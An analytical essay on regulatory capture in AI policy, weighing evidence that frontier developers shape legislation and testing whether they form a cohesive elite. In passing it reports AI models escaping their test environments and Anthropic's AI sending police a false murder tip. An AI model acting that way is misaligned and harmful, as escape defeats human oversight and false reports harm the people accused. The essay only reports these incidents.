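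A long list of meetings between Anthropic and senators who want AI regulation is weak evidence that Anthropic persuaded them of anything. An investigator would learn more from what those senators said and proposed before the company first approached them.

But the help can change the law. Without those 30 hours, the senator's bill might never have left her office. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig objects that such help isn't equally available for every cause. In Matt Yglesias's summary, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011), legislators arrive in Washington caring about several issues and end up spending more time on those that moneyed interests also support. Lessig regards this as corrupt even though nobody takes a bribe.

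I think Lessig's point holds even if Hall and Deardorff's theory is right, because a senator can sincerely agree with a company and still get much more done on the issues where the company helps her.

An investigator therefore has to ask both what an official would have wanted without the company and what she would have got done.

### Four innocent explanations

Shared interests are only one alternative explanation to capture. Officials may also accept what a company tells them because it is true, follow lenient orders from elected politicians, or lack the staff and skill to do better. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* describes cases that fit most of these explanations.

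In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Later writers attributed the decision to pressure from existing stations that wanted to keep out competitors, but Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence of such pressure. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, because it kept costs down and reception quality up.

The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, is a standard example of capture. Christopher Carrigan found that the industry influenced the agency, but that some of the pressure in the industry's favour came from voters and legislators, who had given the agency possibly incompatible aims. In mine safety, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees measurably affected enforcement beyond the industry's influence.

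Regulators' reliance on the industry for information is harder to classify. Nolan McCarty argues that when a subject is complex, regulators need the industry's specialised knowledge, so their decisions may seem to favour the industry even when they are pursuing the public interest. The resulting regulation may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

In AI, at least, companies don't seem to win by citing more evidence in public. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments that US agencies received on 40 AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. The study doesn't cover what companies tell officials in private, or test results that only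 they possess. The paper also describes a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text, so an agency that cites a company's comment hasn't necessarily followed it.

The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Where company and public interests conflict | Timing | Changes of staff | Enforcement |
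|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The company tends to win | Policy moves after the company acts | Favourable treatment weakens when officials with ties to the company leave | Influential companies get gentler treatment than others for the same breach |
| Shared interests | The agreement ends | Officials held their view before the company acted | New officials without ties decide the same way | Officials enforce the rule against the company too |
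| Sound information | The company wins only where its evidence survives outside checks | Policy moves after new evidence, and independent experts move too | New officials who see the same evidence agree | Leniency ends if the evidence changes |
| Orders from politicians | Officials follow the politicians, even against the company | Policy moves after an election or instruction | Policy changes with political appointees | Leniency follows political priorities |
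| Lack of capacity | Officials miss problems whoever benefits | Policy follows budgets and workload | More or better-trained staff improve results | Officials bring few difficult cases against anyone |

None of these signs is decisive. Politicians may order leniency because companies lobbied them, and Congress may underfund an agency for the same reason. In later work on Congress's oversight of agencies, Hall and Miler argue that lobbyists also subsidise legislators who intervene in agencies' decisions. To tell whether a politician's order resulted from a company's lobbying, one has to look at how the politician came to give it.

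A study of American utility regulators illustrates how much a good test can show. Some states shortened the terms of the commissioners who review electricity prices, while others kept long terms throughout. One simple view of capture predicts that shorter terms should mean tougher oversight, because officials have less time to build cosy relationships with a company. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* recounts that formal reviews instead fell further in the states that shortened terms. The share of utilities facing one dropped from about 64 per cent in 1982 to 5 per cent in 1990 in those states, compared with a drop from 57 to 25 per cent in the others.

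Leaver, who carried out the study, thought it fair to reject capture in this case but was less sure what explained the result instead. Commissioners might have avoided reviews so as not to provoke complaints that would damage their careers, or new commissioners might have needed time to learn the job. The study had a comparison group and eight years of data, but the estimated effect, about 26 percentage points, was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

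### How much each piece of evidence should count

Some agreements between companies and governments are much more informative than others, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in 300 of 1,000 AI bills a developer captured the legislators, and in the other 700 the legislators shared its interests. Before looking at a particular bill, an investigator should put the probability of capture at 0.3.

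Suppose an analyst is judging whether a bill reflects capture, and 300 of every 1,000 such bills do. He first looks at provisions that nobody disputes, such as a duty to protect model weights from thieves. The bill matches the developer's position on all of them in 90 per cent of the capture cases and 80 per cent of the others. That makes 270 bills with capture and 560 without, so full agreement raises the probability of capture only from 0.30 to 270/830, or about 0.33.

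He then starts again with provisions on which the developer and independent critics disagreed, such as whether an agency needs a court's permission to block a model. Suppose the developer wins most of these in 60 per cent of the capture cases but only 10 per cent of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability of capture given such wins is

(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

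The same evidence can also count in a company's favor. If the developer doesn't win most of the contested provisions, the probability of capture falls to 0.12/0.75, or 0.16.

Adding more weak evidence of this kind doesn't make up for its weakness. A legislator who agrees with a company about protecting model weights probably agrees with it about reporting thefts for the same reason, so the second agreement adds very little evidence. Five undisputed provisions would raise the probability from 0.3 to about 0.44 if each counted as separate evidence, so their actual effect is probably smaller.

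The answer of 0.72 depends heavily on the assumption that shared interests are the only alternative to capture. Suppose that in 300 of the 700 cases without capture, legislators were following a president who wanted light rules, and that the developer won most contested provisions in half of those. The developer's wins would then include 180 bills with capture, 40 with shared interests and 150 where legislators followed the president. The probability of capture would fall to 180/370, or about 0.49, so an investigator who ignored the president's influence would be much too confident that capture had occurred.

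The result also depends on the prior. With a prior of 0.1 and the original two explanations, the same wins would raise the probability only to 0.4. Sacks and Amodei would presumably start with very different priors, and a single bill might not bring them to agree. They could still agree on which provisions to watch, and each could say beforehand how often he would expect the company to win those provisions if the other were right.

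A win on a contested provision also does not show by itself that the public lost, because the company might have won by having the better argument. The 10 per cent figure is meant to allow for this, but someone who thinks developers usually understand the technology better than their critics would choose a higher one. At 30 per cent, the probability of capture would be 0.18/0.39, or about 0.46.

### Whose public interest?

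All of this assumes that one can recognise a shift away from the public interest. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked AI policy experts in early 2024 what regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but the experts differed on others, including innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty. The objection is that if people can't agree on what the public interest is, an accusation of capture only means that the accuser dislikes the policy.

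Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to state and defend a standard for the public interest, so that others can show where it is wrong. They don't try to settle the standard themselves. It could be what democratic majorities repeatedly choose, or the total of costs and benefits, as in welfare economics. People who disagree about the standard can still agree on whether a policy met it.

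Anthropic's October draft included a clause that would have made the government go to court before blocking a model. Someone who thinks officials must be able to stop a dangerous release within days would call the clause a shift away from the public interest, while someone who worries more about officials blocking harmless models might call it an improvement. Only the first person would have a reason to look for evidence of capture. An accusation of capture therefore depends on a standard for the public interest, but it is still meaningful because both people can check how long a court would take.

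Critics have to choose the standard before they see the final law, because afterward they can always find one that the law fails. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests taking the standard from statutes that Congress has passed, the President has signed and the courts have upheld when challenged. This works well for enforcement. If California stopped applying SB 53 to one developer, the statute would show what the state had failed to do.

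Judging officials against the statute works much less well when the accusation concerns the statute itself. If developers had shaped a federal AI law in their own favor while Congress was writing it, officials could apply every word faithfully and an investigator would find nothing wrong. A critic who suspects this has to state, before Congress votes, which models an agency should be able to stop and how quickly, and then compare the final text with that statement.

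## Whether the frontier developers form a cohesive elite

Sacks accuses one or two companies of bending the rules. Other critics think the leading companies and the government settle the rules among themselves. Austin (2026) complains in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that "a handful of executives and officials" make high-stakes decisions about AI in private, without political accountability.

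The frontier developers' influence on regulation depends heavily on whether they act together. Suppose each of the five spends $10 million lobbying on a bill. If they all want the same clause, $50 million goes toward arguing for it. If three want it and two oppose it, $30 million goes toward arguing for it and $20 million toward arguing against it, and the two opponents know the technology well enough to show officials where the other three exaggerate.

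A *cohesive elite* is a small group whose members know they share a position, stay united across issues and act jointly. Sociologists and political scientists have argued since the 1950s about whether America has one, and the best tests for identifying such a group come from that debate.

### How to recognise an elite

In *The Power Elite*, the sociologist C. Wright Mills (1956) argued that three circles made the biggest decisions in the United States: the heads of large corporations, senior military officers and the politicians at the top of the executive branch. In his account, the Second World War brought them together because executives went to Washington to help run war production, and they stayed in touch afterwards. Most came from well-off families. They met on the same boards and golf courses, and moved into one another's jobs. He considered the core of the elite to be people who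 had held commanding posts in more than one circle, such as the head of a leading arms supplier who became Secretary of Defense.

Mills wrote that the three circles were often in tension and came together only where their interests coincided or in a crisis. He also warned against inferring people's policies from their backgrounds, since a rich man may speak for the poor and a self-made man may serve old money. But he thought the circles' common interests outweighed their quarrels.

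Mills described an elite allied across government, business and the armed forces, so five AI companies could be at most one part of it. Sacks, who has worked in both business and government, fits Mills's description of the core better than Amodei does. Such an elite could therefore run AI policy without including Anthropic.

The political scientist James Meisel set stricter conditions in a book about the Italian theorist Gaetano Mosca, requiring "group consciousness, coherence, and conspiracy". Tromp (2002), in *De wetenschap der politiek*, explains that the members must see themselves as a group with its own identity and interests, feel solidarity with each other, and want to act together, so "conspiracy" needn't mean a secret plot.

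Tromp contrasts this with a looser use of the word, in which an elite is whoever performs best. The world's top five tennis players are an elite in this looser sense even if they dislike each other. The five companies with the best AI models are certainly an elite in the looser sense too, but people easily confuse the two meanings.

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought that Mills had not seriously tested his claim that a small elite holds power. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, Dahl (1958) wrote that the belief that some hidden group runs everything can take a form that is "virtually impossible to disprove". If the mayor turns out not to run the city, the believer can say that the bankers do, and if the bankers lose a vote, the believer can say that someone else stands behind them.

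Dahl's test has three parts. The critic has to define the supposed elite clearly enough that everyone can tell who belongs to it, take a fair sample of important decisions on which that group wanted something different from other likely groups, and show that the group regularly got its way on them. The test requires disagreement for the same reason that one would count only contested provisions, which is that a group doesn't show power by getting what everyone else wanted too.

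Domhoff, a sociologist who has long worked in Mills's tradition and is not a neutral judge of Dahl, concedes part of this. In *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research* (2007), he accepts that Mills studied no decisions and in effect assumed that people who ran such large organisations were powerful. But he thinks researchers can rarely apply Dahl's test with confidence, because politicians hide who did what and the records usually stay closed for years. Decades after Dahl's best-known study, which was of New Haven, Domhoff learned from the mayor's papers that Yale had done even more to bring federal money to the city than he had believed.

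Domhoff would also look at who has the most of what people value, who holds the key posts, and whom informed observers consider powerful. The frontier developers would rank very high on wealth and reputation, so most of the dispute is about whether they win policy fights.

Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, noticed that sociologists kept finding power concentrated while political scientists kept finding it dispersed. They objected that the political scientists, including Dahl, looked only at open decisions. A group can also use its power to keep an issue from coming to a decision. If a town's main employer pollutes the river and no councillor dares to mention it, a count of council votes will miss the employer's power.

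Even if Mills was right about the 1950s, the elite he described may not have lasted. In *The Fracturing of the American Corporate Elite* (2013), the sociologist Mark Mizruchi argued that the heads of large companies had been fairly united and moderate after the war. He credited an active federal government, strong unions, and the big banks, on whose boards executives from many industries met. All three weakened from the 1970s, and many executives lost their positions in the takeovers of the 1980s. In his view, companies still win favours for themselves but seldom act together, even on problems that hurt them all, such as the cost of health care.

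Mizruchi's account suggests that concentration and wealth alone don't produce unity. Companies also need somewhere to meet or a common opponent, and AI developers have recently acquired both.

### What ties the developers together

Google competes with Anthropic and also owns part of it, 14 per cent according to court filings reported in early 2025. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and a month later agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train frontier models, agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic in the same deal and has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. These stakes may have changed since, particularly with Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026.

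Ownership of this kind only slightly weakens the incentive to compete. Suppose Google loses a customer to Anthropic, and with it $100 million in profit. With 14 per cent of Anthropic, Google gets $14 million of that back and is still $86 million worse off. The stake reportedly came without voting rights or a board seat. Mills gives a much stronger example of ties between companies from the age of the railway trusts, when the banker J. P. Morgan's interests held 341 directorships in 112 corporations.

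Sharing a supplier hasn't prevented public disputes either. In January 2026, two months after Nvidia agreed to invest in his company, Amodei said that selling Nvidia's advanced chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

Researchers often move between the laboratories, and many know each other well. But Mills himself wrote that personal acquaintance doesn't imply a unity of policy, and researchers often move because of disagreements. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over how it handled safety. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, publicly criticised its priorities before joining Anthropic in 2024. In 2025 Meta recruited researchers from several rivals with very large pay offers, which did not improve relations between the companies.

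The developers' joint organisations are better evidence of cohesion. In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety research and good practice. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, but Musk's xAI did not. In 2025 the members agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. The members have kept working together, but their agreement to share information doesn't show that they want the same rules. Banks also share information about fraud while they disagree about banking law.

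Cooperation went further in September 2026, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, and Musk proposed that competing laboratories test one another's models before release. According to Fladgate, OpenAI and Anthropic were also negotiating a legally binding agreement to probe each other's commercial models for weaknesses. Austin reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which the laboratories will fund, to coordinate testing and incident reports.

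These endorsements are weak evidence that the industry had become a group. Fladgate reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all just confirmed that models had escaped their test environments, so each company had its own reason to worry and could have acted without a common plan. The endorsements also required little of anyone. Hassabis had stopped running Google's AI work in August, according to The National, so it isn't clear that he spoke for Google. In October, VandeHei and Allen (2026) observed in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that all the leading companies were still pressing ahead.

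A company giving something up for the others would be stronger evidence of cohesion. Suppose a rule would cost Meta $1 billion and save each of the other four developers $500 million. The group would gain $1 billion overall, so in a cohesive group Meta would support the rule and the others would compensate it in some other way. Companies acting separately would fight over the rule. No such trade among the developers has come to light, though a successful one might well stay private.

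### What divides them

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, answered the September endorsements by arguing that laboratories already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace and don't need coordinated intervention. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called warnings of human extinction unscientific and opposed new AI regulation. He also said laboratories that can't contain their experiments should shut down, however.

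Nvidia is mainly a supplier, so Huang's dissent is evidence against a cohesive elite only if the critic counts suppliers as members. A critic who excludes Nvidia because Huang disagrees, but includes it when he attends a meeting with the others, is defining the elite as whoever agrees, which Dahl's requirement of a clear definition rules out.

Zuckerberg's dissent can't be dismissed in this way. OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about how much safety is worth. Altman has said the world should accept some bad outcomes in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it, and he described this as a difference between OpenAI's approach and Anthropic's. OpenAI also saw no need for the antitrust waiver that Amodei wanted, even though the two companies might be expected to agree on antitrust law.

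Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. In 2025 his company xAI sued OpenAI twice, once over its deal with Apple and once accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI denied the claims. Anthropic and people close to OpenAI have also backed rival campaign funds.

The companies disagree even about how to give wealth away. VandeHei and Allen describe three plans from October. Anthropic pledged 5 per cent of its shares to a fund for the public benefit. Musk urged Anthropic to give shares directly to the public instead, then promised every American child a share in his company SpaceX. Altman has suggested giving the federal government a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI.

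According to the encyclopedia article *Social and Political Elites*, defenders of elite theory answer that elites fight over particular interests but agree on basic ideology and on which policies are acceptable. All three giving plans do let the companies' founders decide how the public should benefit. Perhaps the five rivals agree on what matters most, since they all build ever more powerful AI and all think private companies should build it.

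That makes the theory broader but much weaker. Nearly all large car companies agree that private firms should build cars, but we can't infer from this who wrote the emissions rules. Regulatory capture requires the developers to agree about what an oversight body should do.

The developers have some group consciousness by Meisel's conditions. Six companies, including Nvidia, signed the White House accord in September, and executives from several of them came to Buckingham Palace on 4 December to launch AI principles they had helped to write. But Trump and King Charles sent the invitations, and Austin recounts that the accord followed the President's threat to use the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" against companies that tried to slow down. The companies may have little in common beyond answering these summonses, though Mizruchi would probably add that a government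 this threatening could unite them.

There is much less evidence of solidarity, given the lawsuits and public disagreements. The companies do cooperate on testing and on sharing information about dangers, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cooperate most closely. Those three look more like a cohesive group than all five do, but they too have disagreed about state laws and chip exports.

### A network that crosses company lines

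There may be a more cohesive group among people who work on AI safety. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes this group as an epistemic community, a network of people who share values and ideas about what counts as knowledge. Many of its ideas came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, which gives great weight to people who will live in the far future.

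Ahmed and her colleagues looked at four ways this community forms: through online forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. These activities reinforce each other. For example, a student might read a forum post about extinction risk, get career advice from an organisation worried about the same risk, enter an essay competition on it and join a laboratory's safety team. By then she and her teammates would know the same arguments and often the same people. Members of the community have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so people who make decisions keep encountering their ideas.

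The community meets Meisel's first two conditions much better than the developers do, because its members recognise each other and care about a common cause. But it spans the companies, and a safety researcher at OpenAI may have more in common with one at Anthropic than with her own company's lobbyists. If an oversight body came to think like this community, it would be adopting the views of part of the industry's staff and of many outsiders who distrust the industry.

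No single company controls the network, either. Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft bill in October, and the company promised to revise it. The network also doesn't control the government. VandeHei and Allen write that the Trump administration and its allies deeply distrust effective altruism. Ahmed and her colleagues studied how a community forms and keeps its ideas going, so their work can explain why some officials and researchers see AI risk in the same way, but it doesn't show that the community wins political fights.

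### Four decisions

Dahl's test asks who won. The table applies it to four disputes that matter a great deal to the developers.

| Decision | What the developers wanted | The main outside forces | Who had prevailed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal preemption of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted Congress to override many state laws. Anthropic opposed the 2025 moratorium and later proposed a narrower override. | The White House favoured preemption. Many governors, state attorneys general and safety groups opposed it. | The states, in Congress, which had passed no override |
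| Chip export controls | Anthropic wanted tighter controls. Google complained of the burden on cloud companies, and Altman doubted that controls would work. | Nvidia wanted looser controls. Many members of Congress wanted tighter ones. | Nvidia, when Trump allowed sales of its H200 chip to China in December 2025. Amodei was still seeking new limits a year later. |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download | Meta wanted freedom to publish them. Amodei and Hassabis warned of the dangers. OpenAI moved from secrecy to publishing some. | Start-ups, many academics and Nvidia supported open models. Some safety advocates wanted limits. | Supporters of open models, since Congress had not restricted them |
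| Binding limits on pace | Anthropic wanted a law. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's September call for a slower pace. Zuckerberg saw no need for coordination. | Trump and Huang opposed limits. Polls found majorities for a pause. | Opponents of limits. The companies had only a voluntary accord. |

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to attach an override of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. In December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The order can't repeal state laws, but the threat of a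 lawsuit may make state legislatures more cautious.

In December 2025 Trump let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, but not its newest chips, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Anthropic has kept up its campaign. In December 2026 The National reported that Amodei was backing a new measure that faced opposition in the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips.

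The conflict over open-weight models has been less direct, because no frontier developer has campaigned for an outright ban. Amodei told a Senate hearing in 2023 that the trend toward ever larger open models was very dangerous. A year later, a Commerce Department agency advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them yet, and Trump's July 2025 AI plan encouraged them. OpenAI released two open-weight models the following month.

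The five developers didn't share a clear position on any of the four decisions, so they could not win or lose as a group. Some developer got what it wanted in all or nearly all of them, but almost any result will please one company when there are companies on both sides of a dispute. Anthropic was on the winning side of the 2025 Senate vote and on the losing side over pace and the H200. Meta's record is nearly the opposite.

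Three of the four results also came about because Congress did nothing. It enacts only a few per cent of the bills introduced, so anyone who opposed every bill would get their way well over 90 per cent of the time without lobbying. Inaction helped Meta on open models and hurt it on state laws, but neither result is much evidence of how powerful Meta is.

Four cases would be too few to show that the developers had influence, even if they had been united. A group with no influence and an even chance of winning each fight would win all four one time in sixteen.

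The sample is also biased, because it consists of famous disputes, and disputes often become famous because powerful companies disagree. The developers look far more united about building data centres. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all wanted faster permits and more electricity, and in July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up the permits. A poll cited by Austin found that 63 per cent of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction until safeguards exist. The developers therefore wanted something much of the public opposes, and got at least part of it.

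This is the best evidence for a cohesive elite that uses its power, but it is only one case, and the President had his own reasons for wanting data centres, including competition with China. A better study would randomly sample AI decisions from several years, including dull ones about procurement and testing standards, and count those on which the developers agreed and faced real opposition.

### What never came to a vote

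Bachrach and Baratz would look at what Congress never voted on. Austin cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. Congress had passed no such standards by the end of November, and it never voted on binding limits on the pace of development.

If the developers had kept these limits off the agenda, someone should be able to find an instance of it, such as a committee chairman cancelling a hearing after their lobbyists called. Public evidence points more clearly to the President, who opposed new regulation and threatened companies that tried to slow down, while Amodei was trying to put limits on the agenda. Members of Congress who want to ban superintelligent AI have also spoken freely about it.

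The developers could have influenced the agenda less obviously, by signing a voluntary accord that deflected public pressure. *Social and Political Elites* describes an argument that elites can do this with temporary measures. When voters demand action, a senator can point to the accord and say that the companies and the President are already dealing with the problem. This might happen even if every company signed in good faith. To show that it did, a researcher would need to find legislators who had planned to support a bill but withdrew their support because of the accord.

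The administration hasn't left everything to the companies, though. In October Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. According to VandeHei and Allen, the White House responded that companies must report such incidents and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". The demand was firm, although no new statute backed it.

### Does asking for a rule and not getting it count as losing?

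Anthropic has publicly asked for binding limits and hasn't got them. Under Dahl's test, this counts as a loss only if Anthropic wanted the limits, and a company can ask for a rule it doesn't want.

Suppose a law would cost a developer $200 million a year. If the developer's public support makes the law one percentage point more likely to pass, that support has an expected cost of $2 million a year. If it also earns $10 million worth of goodwill with customers and recruits, the developer has a financial incentive to ask for the law while hoping that Congress rejects it. The expected cost is lower when the developer has less influence on Congress.

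Mills wrote of sincerity that "it can only be disproved, never proved". But what a company spends or risks on a request can make it more or less believable. A company that wants a law will usually spend money on it, draft detailed text and annoy people who can hurt it. It will object if legislators offer a weak substitute. It may also do some of what the law would require before it has to.

Anthropic has done several of these things. It drafted a bill, angered an administration that can investigate it, and plans to try a 14-day wait before it uses new models in research. It also withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's testers, which a sceptic can fairly hold against it. On balance, its defeat over the pace of AI development looks real and should count as a loss. Altman, Musk and Hassabis also endorsed slowing down but sacrificed much less to do so, so the absence of a law is very weak evidence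 that they lost anything.

Even Anthropic gained something from the accord. Amodei had asked for legal room to discuss safety with rivals, and the accord gives federal approval to regular meetings at which the companies set safety standards. Austin thinks this looks like a soft antitrust waiver, though the government could still use antitrust law against cooperation it dislikes. A scorer who listed only "binding limits" would record the month as a defeat for Anthropic, but adding "permission to coordinate" to the list would make it a partial victory.

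## Expert interviews and coded news reports

Votes and draft bills are public, but much of what companies do to shape them isn't. A lobbyist can talk a senator out of a clause over dinner without leaving any record. Researchers have tried to study this hidden influence by interviewing people who follow AI policy closely and by searching news reports for signs of it.

### What the experts feared in 2024

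Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, six with advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, and four with think tanks in the EU and Britain. The team did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, and the list of interviewees includes no regulators.

Most interviewees didn't believe companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence the companies had. The majority feared capture that would weaken regulation, in which Congress might exempt particular companies, leave the industry to police itself, or put the legal duties on businesses that use a model instead of the developer that built it. One interviewee pointed to the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, in which companies had pushed for a broad open-source exemption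 and a higher computing threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced.

Only three interviewees discussed using AI rules to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it mattered. One said that developers weren't seeking barriers to entry because their products weren't yet commercially successful. Another thought such barriers were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars.

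A former congressional staffer described how a large company could burden its rivals by asking for a law that matched its existing practices. The company would spend little more on compliance, while its competitors would have to reach the same level. Amodei's proposal on embedded evaluators fits this description, but a company that sincerely supported the policy would ask for the same law.

Several of these answers are out of date. Sacks and Ferguson are now most vocal in alleging capture that keeps out new competitors, and Anthropic has sold enough to go public. The point about training costs has held up better. A $10 million audit adds 1 per cent to the cost of training a $1 billion model, which will deter few companies that can afford the training, but it adds 20 per cent for a company that can train a nearly equivalent model for $50 million.

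The technology industry's history also supports the doubters. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, yet it describes the industry as "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. It argues that large technology firms have more often exploited existing rules. That history is a reason to start with a low prior for capture that keeps out new entrants, though Anthropic's draft bill is a more direct attempt to write new rules than that history would suggest.

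The interviewees also said little about enforcement, probably because no authority in America, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 have since given officials rules they can enforce or neglect. None of the interviewees thought companies were trying to capture policy through the structure of oversight. Anthropic's draft bill and the developers' plan for their own standards authority both came after the interviews.

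### The channels they named

The interviewer showed people a list of mechanisms from research on capture, invited them to add others, and asked which were most relevant to AI policy at the time.

| Channel | Interviews naming it, of 17 | What interviewees described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies influence which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies and trade associations hold private meetings, dinners and panels |
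| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund university research and supply the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of their models and publicise favourable uses |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials defer to famous executives and technical experts |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles and host events with news outlets |
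| Donations and gifts | 4 | Companies and investors give money to candidates or offer officials speaking engagements |
| Information overload | 1 | Many companies sent comments on a federal guide to managing AI risk |

The figures count how many interviews named each channel, which is a poor guide to how well the channel works. Small differences between the figures are not meaningful, since information management and academic capture would have swapped ranks if one interviewee had named the former instead of the latter.

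Companies set the agenda partly by telling officials that regulation would make America lose its race with China. They also published voluntary rules, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which some interviewees expected to become the template for legislation. The former congressional staffer said companies preferred to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military, which knows its own statistics better and can always produce more.

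Agenda-setting is hard to tell from agreement, though. Many officials worried about China before any AI company mentioned it to them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looks for agenda-setting by coding statements in the transcripts of six Senate hearings for common assumptions about AI. A transcript can show that a senator and a chief executive share an assumption, but not who held it first.

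Developers' status can also help either side of the debate over regulation. One interviewee said executives who opposed regulation dismissed outside experts as old and out of date, and claimed that people who actually build AI aren't afraid of it. Since the September endorsements of a slower pace, an official who defers to builders could end up supporting strict rules too.

### A hundred news articles

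The second study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), describes how much the politics had changed by the end of 2025. By then, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Mark Zuckerberg had pledged tens of millions of dollars to political funds. Only four of the 2024 interviewees had named donations as an important channel of influence, though another had expected them to become one.

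Seven experts built a taxonomy of capture mechanisms by meeting every week for ten months to discuss news about AI regulation. It has 27 mechanisms in five categories. Four involve direct influence on policy, such as lobbying. Three are conflicts of interest, including the revolving door. Four work through the market, for example when companies set standards in a consortium that leaves others out. Six are ways of evading the law, and ten are ways of influencing knowledge and public debate, such as exaggerating what AI can do.

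The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 articles and found 249 instances. But the articles came from two very different samples. The first was 25 articles drawn at random from 100 that the experts had collected, for which the team had deliberately chosen stories about regulation and capture.

The other 75 came from Reuters. The team searched Google News for articles on AI policy published around the British, Korean and French AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and got 24,629 results. It chose Reuters for its reliability and kept only Reuters articles whose titles contained at least one of 17 terms, such as "OpenAI", "summit", "antitrust" or "rule". That left 683 articles. The researchers read the titles, cut the list to 181 and sampled from those.

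Lobbying appears in 40 per cent of the experts' articles (10 of 25) and 3 per cent of the Reuters articles (2 of 75). Birhane and colleagues don't explain the gap, but their selection rules probably account for much of it. People who meet weekly to discuss capture will notice and save stories about lobbying. The list of title words for the Reuters articles didn't include "lobby", so a story headlined "Tech firms lobby to soften EU's AI law" would have been excluded, while one about an antitrust case could have been kept. News agencies also report many events on the day they happen, whereas lobbying often comes to light only after a long investigation.

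Lobbying appeared in 12 per cent of the articles in the two samples combined. If the team had taken 75 articles from the experts and 25 from Reuters, the figure would have been about 31 per cent, even though the companies would have lobbied just as much.

The same problem affects the study's count of ten revolving-door cases, which appear in 24 per cent of the experts' articles and 5 per cent of those from Reuters. Six were in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, two American and two British, an official kept a stake in a company while in office. These cases show that such conflicts exist, but not how common they are among officials who deal with AI.

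Reuters articles from around the Paris summit in early 2025 contained about three mechanisms each, up from about two around the earlier events. Companies may have become more aggressive, or reporters may have become more interested in them. Donald Trump had also just returned to office, which gave Reuters many more stories about technology executives and government.

### How the readers disagreed

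Two members of the team independently labelled each article. Their labels were identical for 21 of the 100 articles, partly overlapped for 44, and did not overlap for 35.

The two readers identified at least one mechanism in common in 65 per cent of the articles, which is better than chance. If each had picked two of the 27 mechanisms at random, they would have shared at least one about 15 per cent of the time, or about 31 per cent with three picks each. But in the other 35 per cent of articles they saw entirely different mechanisms, even though they were trained and had agreed on definitions beforehand.

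They then discussed every disagreement and dropped the labels they couldn't agree on. One reader had labelled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of the German government. The team decided that coercion required an explicit threat and removed the label. Such discussion corrects mistakes, but it doesn't show whether another pair of readers would also have arrived at 249.

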